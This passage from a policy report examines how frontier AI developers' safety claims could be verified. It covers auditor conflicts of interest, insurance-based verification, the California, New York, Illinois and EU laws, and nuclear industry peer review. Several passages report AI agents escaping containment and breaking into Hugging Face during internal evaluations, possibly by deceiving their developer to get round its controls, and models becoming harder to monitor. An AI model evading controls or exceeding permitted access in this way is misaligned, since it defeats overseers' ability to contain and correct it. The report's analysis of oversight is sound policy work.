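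The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and pollution at the plants fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the explanation can't be that the experiment attracted more honest auditors.

Almost all of the reduction under accurate audits came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues trace this to how the regulator punished violations, since a serious penalty was likely only for extreme ones. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants only slightly over the limit, it did so in less than 10%.

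Because the four changes were introduced together, the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise that comparison. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because an assigned auditor could accept a side payment from the plant if there were no repeat readings, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if auditors were not assigned. They also warn that the benefits might fade after two years if, for example, the colleges began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

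Gujarat adopted much of the scheme tested in the trial. 3ie, a research organisation that supported the study, reports in *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* that a revised scheme of January 2015 provided for random allocation of auditors, a predetermined fee and expert rechecks. J-PAL, a research network that several of the economists belong to, describes the changes as among those tested in the trial in its press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

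### What competition did to emissions tests

The Gujarat trial showed that auditors report differently when plants no longer hire them, but it did not vary how many rivals an auditor had. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied the effect of competition in New York State, which licenses private garages, dealers and petrol stations to test vehicle emissions, using 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so facilities compete for drivers by passing their cars rather than by charging less. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the following year, and a loyal customer's repairs are worth far more than the test fee.

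Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each competitor turned more than one in a hundred failures into a pass. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no facility had had a competitor that close. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect.

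To check whether areas with more testing facilities simply have cleaner cars, the researchers controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage. They also looked at facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a city's police cars. These facilities have no customers to lose, and they did not pass more cars when more facilities were nearby. The effect of competition also appeared almost entirely in cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate. Mechanics could erase a car's stored fault codes, and the rules let more of the older cars pass before the codes reappeared. However, competitors were not randomly assigned to neighbourhoods, and the researchers say they cannot definitively interpret the relationship as causal.

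New facilities reacted to competitors much more strongly than established ones. This fits the arithmetic above, since a newcomer has few customers to lose if the state revokes its licence. It is also a problem for Hadfield and Clark, who count on new companies entering the market. New York did enforce its licensing rules. In 2010 its motor vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 inspection licences and suspended 109.

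Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the best-known case of this conflict. Bond issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's study of a single agency, where the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. According to Bennett and colleagues, Becker and Milbourn found that ratings rose when a third agency entered the market. So having only a few large, famous certifiers does not guarantee honest certification, even though each has a great deal to lose. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge in advance, so they would be paid even if the issuer disliked the rating. An agency then had less to lose by disappointing an issuer, but the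 issuer could still hire another agency for its next bond.

### How much of this applies to AI

A frontier developer that picks its own certifier has the same conflict of interest as the customers in Gujarat, New York and the bond market, who wanted a favourable result, could choose who gave it, and did not bear most of the harm if it was false. The finding that the same audit firms behaved differently under different rules should also discourage anyone from relying on the good character of today's AI assessors. A market that rewards leniency will, over time, give more of the work to assessors who are willing to mislead the public, even though many of today's are researchers who care about safety and would be reluctant to do so.

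Leniency grew for New York's older cars, whose test left room for manipulation. AI assessments also leave a lot of room. An assessor decides how long to search for a dangerous ability, which tools to give the model, and whether an ambiguous answer counts as help. A certifier could make each of these choices leniently without recording a false number.

The sums at stake, however, are very different. A Gujarati auditor could easily absorb the loss of one plant's business because there were hundreds of others. A frontier certifier might have only two clients, and losing either could put it out of business. Frontier developers are also under much closer public scrutiny than textile plants, so journalists or former employees might expose a false pass that officials had missed. This would raise p, although scrutiny tends to be greatest after something has gone wrong.

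The largest difference is in measurement. The engineering colleges tested the same outlets with the same equipment as the auditors, and compared the result with a legal limit. No such limit exists for a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen, and two competent teams can reach different answers because one was better at eliciting the model's capabilities. A disagreement between a certifier and a checker is therefore much weaker evidence of dishonesty than it was in Gujarat, which makes it harder to justify revoking a licence.

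Plants cut their pollution where they expected the regulator to act on an accurate report. California's law attaches no penalty to a bad finding by an IVO, so even an honest audit might change little.

### Four ways to weaken the conflict

Random assignment stops developers from shopping for a lenient certifier. With only a handful of developers and certifiers, it would need some exceptions, for example where a certifier's staff recently worked for the developer or still own its shares. A certifier that specialises in open-weight models may also be a poor match for a company that releases none. An agency could handle this by drawing at random from the certifiers qualified for each job. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it surely does at a frontier laboratory.

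However, assigning certifiers removes the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on to keep methods current. Certifiers would compete instead for the approval of the agency that assigns the work. The agency could give more work to certifiers whose results prove accurate, much as the accuracy bonus rewarded auditors in Gujarat, but it would then have to judge the quality of their methods itself.

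*Pooled fees* remove the remaining link between a certifier's findings and its pay. Developers would pay a levy into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and the fund would pay the certifiers. The fees must be high enough to cover honest work, which Gujarat's old prices were not, because an assigned certifier on a low fee would still be tempted to skip tests. A levy on six companies would also give them a shared interest in keeping it small, so the law should protect the budget from their lobbying.

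*Back-checks*, in which a second assessor repeats part of the first one's work, are in one respect easier for AI than for pollution. A plant's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can preserve an exact copy of the model the certifier tested, so a change in the model can't explain a different result. It is harder for the second assessor to repeat interviews or to inspect a company's security as it was three months ago. Back-checks also won't catch errors caused by a flawed method if both assessors use it.

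A 2012 economic theory paper by Rahman, which Duflo and colleagues mention, suggests a partial remedy. It proposes that whoever employs an inspector should sometimes secretly change the thing under inspection, to see whether the inspector reports the change. A government could ask a developer to build a hidden flaw into a copy of its model, then give the copy to the certifier as if it were the real product. The government would know the right answer in advance, which it doesn't in an ordinary back-check. The test would expose a careless certifier well before a real disaster did. It would be less useful for detecting dishonesty, because a developer colluding with the certifier could tip it off.

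*Rotation* forces a developer to change certifiers after a fixed period. In its final year, the certifier is about to lose the client anyway, so it gives up nothing by failing the developer. The conflict of interest remains in earlier years, and a reputation for leniency still helps the certifier win its next contract. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors were misreporting 29% of readings, so rotation alone did not solve the problem there. Rotation also discards what the certifier has learned about a complicated company. With three certifiers in the market, a developer would soon return to the first one.

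The combination of random assignment, pooled fees and back-checks has the best evidence behind it, though that evidence comes from factories. The evidence is also for all the parts working together, so adopting only the cheapest part would be a mistake.

### Should insurers do the verifying?

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that licensing certifiers does not cure the conflict of interest created when developers pay them, because licensing depends on officials who can judge the certifiers' work. He would instead require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurer do the verifying, so that the verifier loses money when it is wrong.

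The developer would still choose its insurer and pay it, but the insurer would have to pay for harms the developer caused. The insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk, and lose the client to a competitor if it overestimated the risk. It could employ the same experts as a certifier, or hire an independent firm to test the models, and could make continued coverage conditional on repairs. The government would set a minimum amount of coverage and check that insurers could pay their claims. Weil says neither task requires the government to judge whether a model is safe.

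Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the private American body whose mark appears on billions of products. On his account, UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who needed to know which electrical equipment would burn buildings down. It earned its authority while it answered to these insurers, who paid for its mistakes. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, and supporters of private certification often cite UL as proof that they can pay for honest testing. Weil thinks this works because a toaster's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they insist on a mark they can trust. Buyers of frontier AI have less reason to insist, since much of the risk falls on others.

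This explains well why UL's present business model may not suit AI, but it is weaker evidence for insurance. Fire insurers in the 1890s could learn from frequent fires, whereas insurers of frontier AI would have few policyholders and, hopefully, very few catastrophes to learn from. Weil replies that insurers have covered new risks without a record of losses before, including the first satellite launches and nuclear reactors. They need only set a price at which they are willing to offer coverage, and can charge more to developers whose systems are hard to evaluate.

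His proposal works when the insurer has enough capital to cover the damage, but it can stop working when the damage would far exceed that capital. Suppose an insurer with $5 billion in capital would give up an expected $25 million by refusing to cover an unsafe developer. If the developer's model has a 1-in-100 chance of causing $3 billion in damage, the insurer expects to pay $30 million in claims, so it refuses or demands repairs. Now suppose the model instead has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm to society is $100 million, more than three times as large. But the insurer can lose only its $5 billion, so its expected loss is $500,000, far less than the $25 million it would give up by refusing, and it has a financial incentive to write the policy.

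Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect extreme risks of very low probability, because an insurer facing a claim far beyond its means has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He gives an estimate of $16 trillion for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States and accepts that no pool of private capital could cover it. He therefore limits the insurance requirement to losses that private companies can pay, and suggests other measures for larger ones.

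One proposal is to make every frontier developer pay a share of the costs of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators must after an accident at another company's reactor. This would put more money at risk and give developers a reason to watch one another, but even their combined assets might fall well short of the damage. Another proposal is a public fund for losses above what insurers can bear, like the US fund for terrorism. It would help victims but would not make insurers more careful, since the money would not be theirs. Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages after a near miss, large enough to reflect the disaster that almost happened. These could reach the developer while it is still solvent, but only if someone suffers a loss, sues and can prove how close the disaster came.

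His best argument is that the same precautions often prevent both small and large harms. Better protection against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents would reduce ordinary claims as well as the risk of catastrophe. He notes that the break-in at Hugging Face involved weakened safeguards and a failure of containment, both of which could also contribute to something much worse. But the overlap is only partial. An insurer that mostly pays for fraud, faulty advice and data breaches will concentrate on preventing those. A safeguard against biological weapons costs the developer money and annoys legitimate scientists, and it may not prevent any ordinary claims.

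For these extreme risks, Weil would keep "targeted public oversight", require insurers to disclose their assessments, and make insurers liable for false ones. But extreme risks are the main reason for treating frontier AI differently from other products. If the government has to oversee those risks directly, it needs much of the expertise that his plan was supposed to make unnecessary. Mandatory insurance could still take over much of the routine checking, and it would give developers a financial reason to make their systems easier to inspect.

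## Legal mandates: what the law requires and whether the state can check it

Weil leaves the most extreme risks to public oversight, which depends on what governments can already require of frontier developers and whether they would detect violations. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had all passed laws that apply to these developers. None requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

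Legal mandates come in four strengths. The weakest requires a developer to publish a frontier AI framework, meaning its written rules for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. The second also requires the developer to follow the framework, and the third adds an outside audit of whether it did. The strictest forbids the release of a model until someone has approved it.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and the developer skips the test to meet a launch date. If the law requires only that the developer publish its framework, the developer has done nothing illegal. If the law also requires the developer to follow the framework, the state can fine it, provided the state finds out. An annual audit makes the state more likely to find out, though perhaps months after the launch. If the law requires approval before release,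 the developer cannot release the model until it runs the test.

### Four laws on the scale

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Which developers | Revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; lighter duties for smaller frontier developers | Revenue above $500 million | As in California | All providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties for the most advanced |
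| What they owe | Publish and follow a framework; report on models and incidents | Much the same | The same, plus an annual independent audit | Documentation; for the most advanced, assessing and reducing large-scale risks |
| Who checks | The Attorney General, relying on reports and tips | A new state office and the Attorney General | An auditor the developer hires, then the Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office |
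| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects the model's weights, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The law leaves the answers to the developer, which can set its danger threshold high or low and can change its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

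Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (GovAI and others, Carnegie Endowment, November 2026) is more positive, arguing that the law lets public bodies verify what companies claim. On this point the statute supports the critics. Officials receive reports, and employees who raise concerns get legal protection, but the law creates no power to inspect a laboratory or test a model.

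The reports may also leave out alarming events. Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most categories of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, had materially increased catastrophic risk by doing so, and had not been in a test designed to provoke such deception. Lawyers could dispute whether the break-in met those conditions.

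Amendments weakened SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the definitions of several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, according to another analysis from the California Legislature. The bill's predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further still. According to Lawfare, it would have required third-party audits and a way to shut models down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harms.

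New York followed a similar course. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the legislature cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and adopted California's revenue threshold. But New York's amended law gives a regulator, the state's Department of Financial Services, broad authority to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says a dedicated office in the department will do this.

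Illinois also requires an audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict its notes.

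The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the trial there. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, but may redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and the Attorney General receives the redacted copy. If the developer redacts the worst finding, officials may have only its description of what it removed. The audit also covers compliance rather than safety, so an auditor should report that a developer complied if it faithfully followed a weak framework.

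The EU AI Act imposes its own safety duty instead of holding developers to frameworks they write themselves. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, including chemical and biological attacks, cyber offence and loss of control. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives companies an agreed way to show that they comply. According to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

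The Act does not require an annual audit like the one in Illinois, but officials can demand documents, evaluate a model themselves, order changes and remove the model from the European market. Of the four laws, the EU's gives the state the strongest powers, although they apply after a model's release rather than before.

### The argument for compulsion

The case for a legal mandate has four premises: voluntary assurance fails where the public needs it most, only law can bind every developer, only the state can compel access and stop a release, and penalties change what developers do.

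A developer that expects a bad result can decline a voluntary check, such as the audits that California's SB 813 makes available. Competition makes declining more tempting. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in an interview reported in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that companies under competitive pressure may release products they have not tested enough. Still, in its findings for SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry practice, but objected that some of them reported too little or inconsistently.

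The argument for a mandate can therefore hold even when some developers behave well. Their good conduct may even explain why some of them want one, since a company that already pays for careful testing benefits when the law makes its competitors pay too. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald.

However, a law binds only the developers its definitions cover. If a start-up had raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing, it could train the most capable model in the world and California would not require it to have a safety framework, because it had no revenue the year before. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model on release and report serious incidents, but nobody could hold it to a safety plan.

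Developers that want customers in California or Europe must follow the rules there wherever they are based, and Virkkunen told dpa that several Chinese companies had received binding requests for information. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three American laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers release the same models across the country. But a company that used its most dangerous model only internally, in a country without such a law, could avoid all of these laws.

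The power to compel access most clearly distinguishes a state from other checkers. METR examined Anthropic's work because Anthropic invited it. A private certifier can drop an uncooperative client but can't force it to open its records, whereas a state can if the legislature allows it. A mandate may leave this power unused, as SB 53 does, since its only sanction against a developer that ignores its own framework is a fine.

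### Do inspections and penalties change conduct?

California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which let economists measure their effect. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces in dangerous industries with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have picked but didn't. Inspections cut injury rates by 9.4%, although the data are consistent with anything from about 2% to 18%. Inspections also cut the cost of injuries by 26%. The economists found no evidence that the inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

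Inspecting plants more often had much less effect in Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, the economists who ran the auditing trial, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a separate experiment that doubled the rate of inspection at randomly chosen plants (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The regulator cited these plants for violations more than twice as often as the others, but was no more likely to impose costly penalties on them. The plants complied only slightly more, and their average pollution did not fall significantly.

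Part of the explanation is that the experiment sent the extra inspectors to plants at random, so they mostly found moderate violations, which the Gujarat regulator rarely punished. The regulator already concentrated its own inspections on the plants it suspected most. Half of all plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and her co-authors estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

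California's inspections were random too, but they were in industries where many workplaces probably had something worth fixing. An inspector can see that a saw has no guard and order the owner to fit one. The owner also has a financial reason to do it, because injuries raise insurance costs and keep employees off work. A factory that cleans its smoke pays for the equipment, but its neighbours get most of the benefit. Neither experiment varied the size of penalties, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference penalties caused.

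A frontier developer is like a polluting factory in that much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so inspections that carry no consequences will probably change little. Inspections should be easier to target for AI than for pollution, because there are only a handful of developers and a regulator can watch them all closely.

The fines look much less promising, at least in America. Suppose a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year can gain $50 million by skipping a month of testing it promised in its framework. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so the developer would profit even if it were certain to be caught, unless the Attorney General could prove 50 violations. The EU's maximum would be 3% of revenue, or $600 million, so a one-in-twelve chance of paying it would cancel the gain. Actual fines may be well below the maximum, but bad publicity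 and private lawsuits would add to the cost, and in California they may well deter developers more than the fine does.

### Whether the state has anyone to send

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, days before the EU's powers to enforce the AI Act began, that the unit responsible for using them had 36 staff. If the unit concentrated on six frontier developers, it could assign six people to each. That is enough to read documents closely and ask good questions, but probably not to repeat the developers' safety tests.

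So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions, sending its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides these requests into two groups. The first concerned the safety and security of models, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Each request must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.

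In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, writing as a representative of such providers, describes the AI Office's supervision before August as very cooperative. He says the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. It has also opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

The summer's hacking incidents are the first serious test of these powers. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In the autumn, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked them how many incidents there had been, how the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports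 that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Even if proceedings began in December, that would be about five months after the break-in at Hugging Face. The AI Act may also be awkward to apply, because it has exemptions for research and the agents escaped during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during that research.

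Five months is slow compared with the pace of model releases, but reasonable for a new office handling its first large case. A more serious weakness is that officials still depend on what companies tell them. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three research and advocacy groups, with supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They also ask the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

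The United States had some of the expertise but not the powers. In 2023 the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within its standards agency. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models, but it had no authority to demand access or delay a release. Its first director left in February 2025, and that June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept testing models for national security risks, but also became a contact point for industry and a defender of American companies against foreign regulation. Its experts could still do useful work, but the government had changed the office's purpose without needing a vote in Congress.

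### Technology and governments change

SB 53 identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them. If a better method produced an equally capable model with half the computing power, that model could fall outside the law. An earlier draft let the Attorney General update the definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) explains that the final version instead has the Department of Technology recommend updates to the legislature. Lawmakers can ignore these recommendations, the first of which are due by 1 January 2027. New York's new office, by contrast, can adopt rules without waiting for another statute, though that power is a target for lobbying.

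AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify*, by GovAI and other contributors, reaches a similar conclusion from what it calls an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed. It therefore argues that SB 53 should generate the evidence for better laws. This is a good argument for a first law if a second one follows. But California's public reports may not contain much of that evidence, because the state will combine and anonymise incident data before publishing it.

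In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI, which Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes as a threat to SB 53. That statute also does not apply where federal law overrides it. European regulators face pressure too. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares.

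Repealing a statute is still harder than revoking an executive order, and several governments would have to change course before developers were free of all four laws. A voluntary commitment is easier to reverse than any of these laws, because the company that made it can withdraw it. Politics can also strengthen a mandate. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, expects that audit requirements could return under California's next governor.

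Capture is harder to rule out. Developers may have supported the Illinois law because they thought it sensible, but also because they thought it would be easy to comply with. The small number of experts adds to the risk, since people who write, enforce and obey the rules may expect to work together later. According to the list of contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on *Trust but Verify*, is now at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them behaved improperly.

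Public regulators have some defences that private certifiers lack, such as legislative hearings, rules against conflicts of interest, and laws that let outsiders request documents. California's SB 53 weakens outsiders' access to documents about frontier AI by exempting incident reports and internal risk summaries from the state's public records law. The exemption has good security reasons, but it makes a lenient regulator harder to detect.

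### When developers write their own duties

In February 2026, only a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by failing to follow its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group read the framework as requiring extra safeguards to stop such a model from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied, according to *Fortune*, that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. The company said it was confident that it had complied.

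This is an allegation, not a finding, and only the Attorney General can take it to court. But the disagreement was about the meaning of a promise that OpenAI had written itself. A developer that promises "two weeks of testing by at least five outside experts" breaks the law if it uses four, while one that promises "appropriate expert testing" can defend almost anything. A law of this kind therefore gives these developers' lawyers a reason to prefer the vaguer wording the next time the frameworks are revised.

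The law does limit this by prohibiting developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and by requiring them to publish a justification for any important change. Journalists and researchers can also compare frameworks and embarrass a company whose promises are weaker than its competitors'. These pressures are useful, but none of them sets a minimum. An annual audit doesn't set one either, because an auditor in Illinois will have to apply the same vague sentence.

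A common standard would help more. The EU's Code of Practice gives every signatory the same text, so a developer cannot lower its duties by rewriting them. New York's office could perhaps do something similar by issuing rules on how specific a framework must be. *Trust but Verify* lists this question among the choices California still has to make. However, officials need more expertise to write detailed rules well, and such rules need updating sooner.

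### Approval before release

Amodei and Third Way both want a government body to be able to block a model before the public can use it. The best reason for this power is that some harm cannot be undone. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, people will download copies, and no later fine or order can retrieve them all. A fine is also a poor remedy when a catastrophe causes more damage than the developer could ever pay for.

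Approval also changes who has to produce the evidence. Under SB 53, the state must prove a violation using records that the developer holds. If the law required approval instead, the developer would have to satisfy the checker first, and withholding evidence would delay approval. Because every developer would face the same rule, a company that tests carefully would be less likely to lose customers to one that doesn't.

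But a model can be dangerous before it is released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a check just before release would have come too late. The rule would have to apply earlier, perhaps before a developer uses a powerful model extensively inside the company. This would give officials a say in the daily work of a research laboratory, which is much more intrusive than inspecting a finished product.

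The workload could also be too much for the checkers. Suppose a thorough audit takes six people a month. A unit of 36 people could then complete 72 audits a year, just enough for six developers that each release one new or substantially modified model a month. Nobody would be left to investigate incidents or follow up old findings. Private auditors could share the work, but there are still few of them, and states are only beginning to organise a supply. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* notes that Virginia has directed a legislative commission to recommend how the state might license them.

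If auditors are scarce and every day of delay is expensive, developers will press for shorter audits. The government may too, if it fears that foreign competitors are catching up. A hurried approval could be worse than none, because customers and other regulators might rely on it. Officials could also be too cautious, because the public would blame them for approving a model that caused a disaster but would rarely notice the benefits of one they had wrongly held back. Newsom had a related concern when he vetoed SB 1047. He thought the bill would restrict frontier AI too broadly and did not suit the pace of technical change.

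These objections are much weaker against a narrow rule. A legislature could require approval only when a developer first builds a model that crosses a danger threshold, or wants to publish the weights of one that has crossed it. Routine updates would need only the annual audit, unless they added a dangerous capability. The rule could apply before extensive internal use as well as before release, and it would produce few enough cases for a small staff to examine properly. A public body would have to define the threshold, because a developer that set its own could avoid the audit by setting it high.

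## Professional peer review: how it works and what it needs

Even a regulator that has to approve only a few dangerous models a year needs people who can judge a developer's evidence, and most of those people work for developers. In professional peer review, these engineers and managers inspect another company's safety work and later open their own to the same inspection.

Academic journals use the same name for something quite different. A journal's referee reads a finished manuscript and advises the editor whether to publish it, usually without seeing the laboratory. Industrial reviewers go to the workplace, watch people do their jobs, and return later to see what has changed. Commercial auditors make visits too, but they sell their services to the companies they inspect and do not open their own business to those clients in return. (Accounting firms do both, since they sell audits to clients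 and also review one another's auditing.)

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict public regulation, but also told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. Before the accident, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", according to Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

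In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's inspections because it wanted to know whether oil companies could copy them. A team of about 20 people visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were industry employees on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up their findings and discussing them with INPO's president. They looked at operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and watched operators work through simulator exercises. INPO avoided checklists so that plants would not aim merely to satisfy them.

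INPO has since made its visits more flexible. Its own account, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), describes full reviews by 18 to 25 people alternating with smaller visits, whose core team can be as small as four. Between visits, INPO's staff monitor data from every plant and spend more time on plants that seem to be declining. INPO has about 375 staff and a budget of roughly $110 million, mostly from members' dues. It expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

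Each site gets a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. When the Deepwater Horizon commission published its report, about 40% of sites had a 1, 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a site with a 4 had to explain the grade to the others at that meeting. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated the sites with a 1 and did not mention the rest.

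The public sees none of these grades. INPO posts useful lessons on a members-only website after removing the plant's name.

### What gives a bad grade its force

Nuclear utilities act on reviews by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) partly to avoid embarrassment in front of their peers. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," one nuclear executive told Claims Journal (2010). A low grade also costs money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' mutual insurer for damage at their own sites, charges well-rated plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had found equally good oversight elsewhere. As of 2011, none had left.

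The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, provides a further check beyond the insurer. INPO expects utilities to report their own violations of federal rules, but makes sure the NRC learns of any they don't report. If a utility ignores INPO's findings, INPO can take the matter to the utility's board of directors and eventually suspend its membership.

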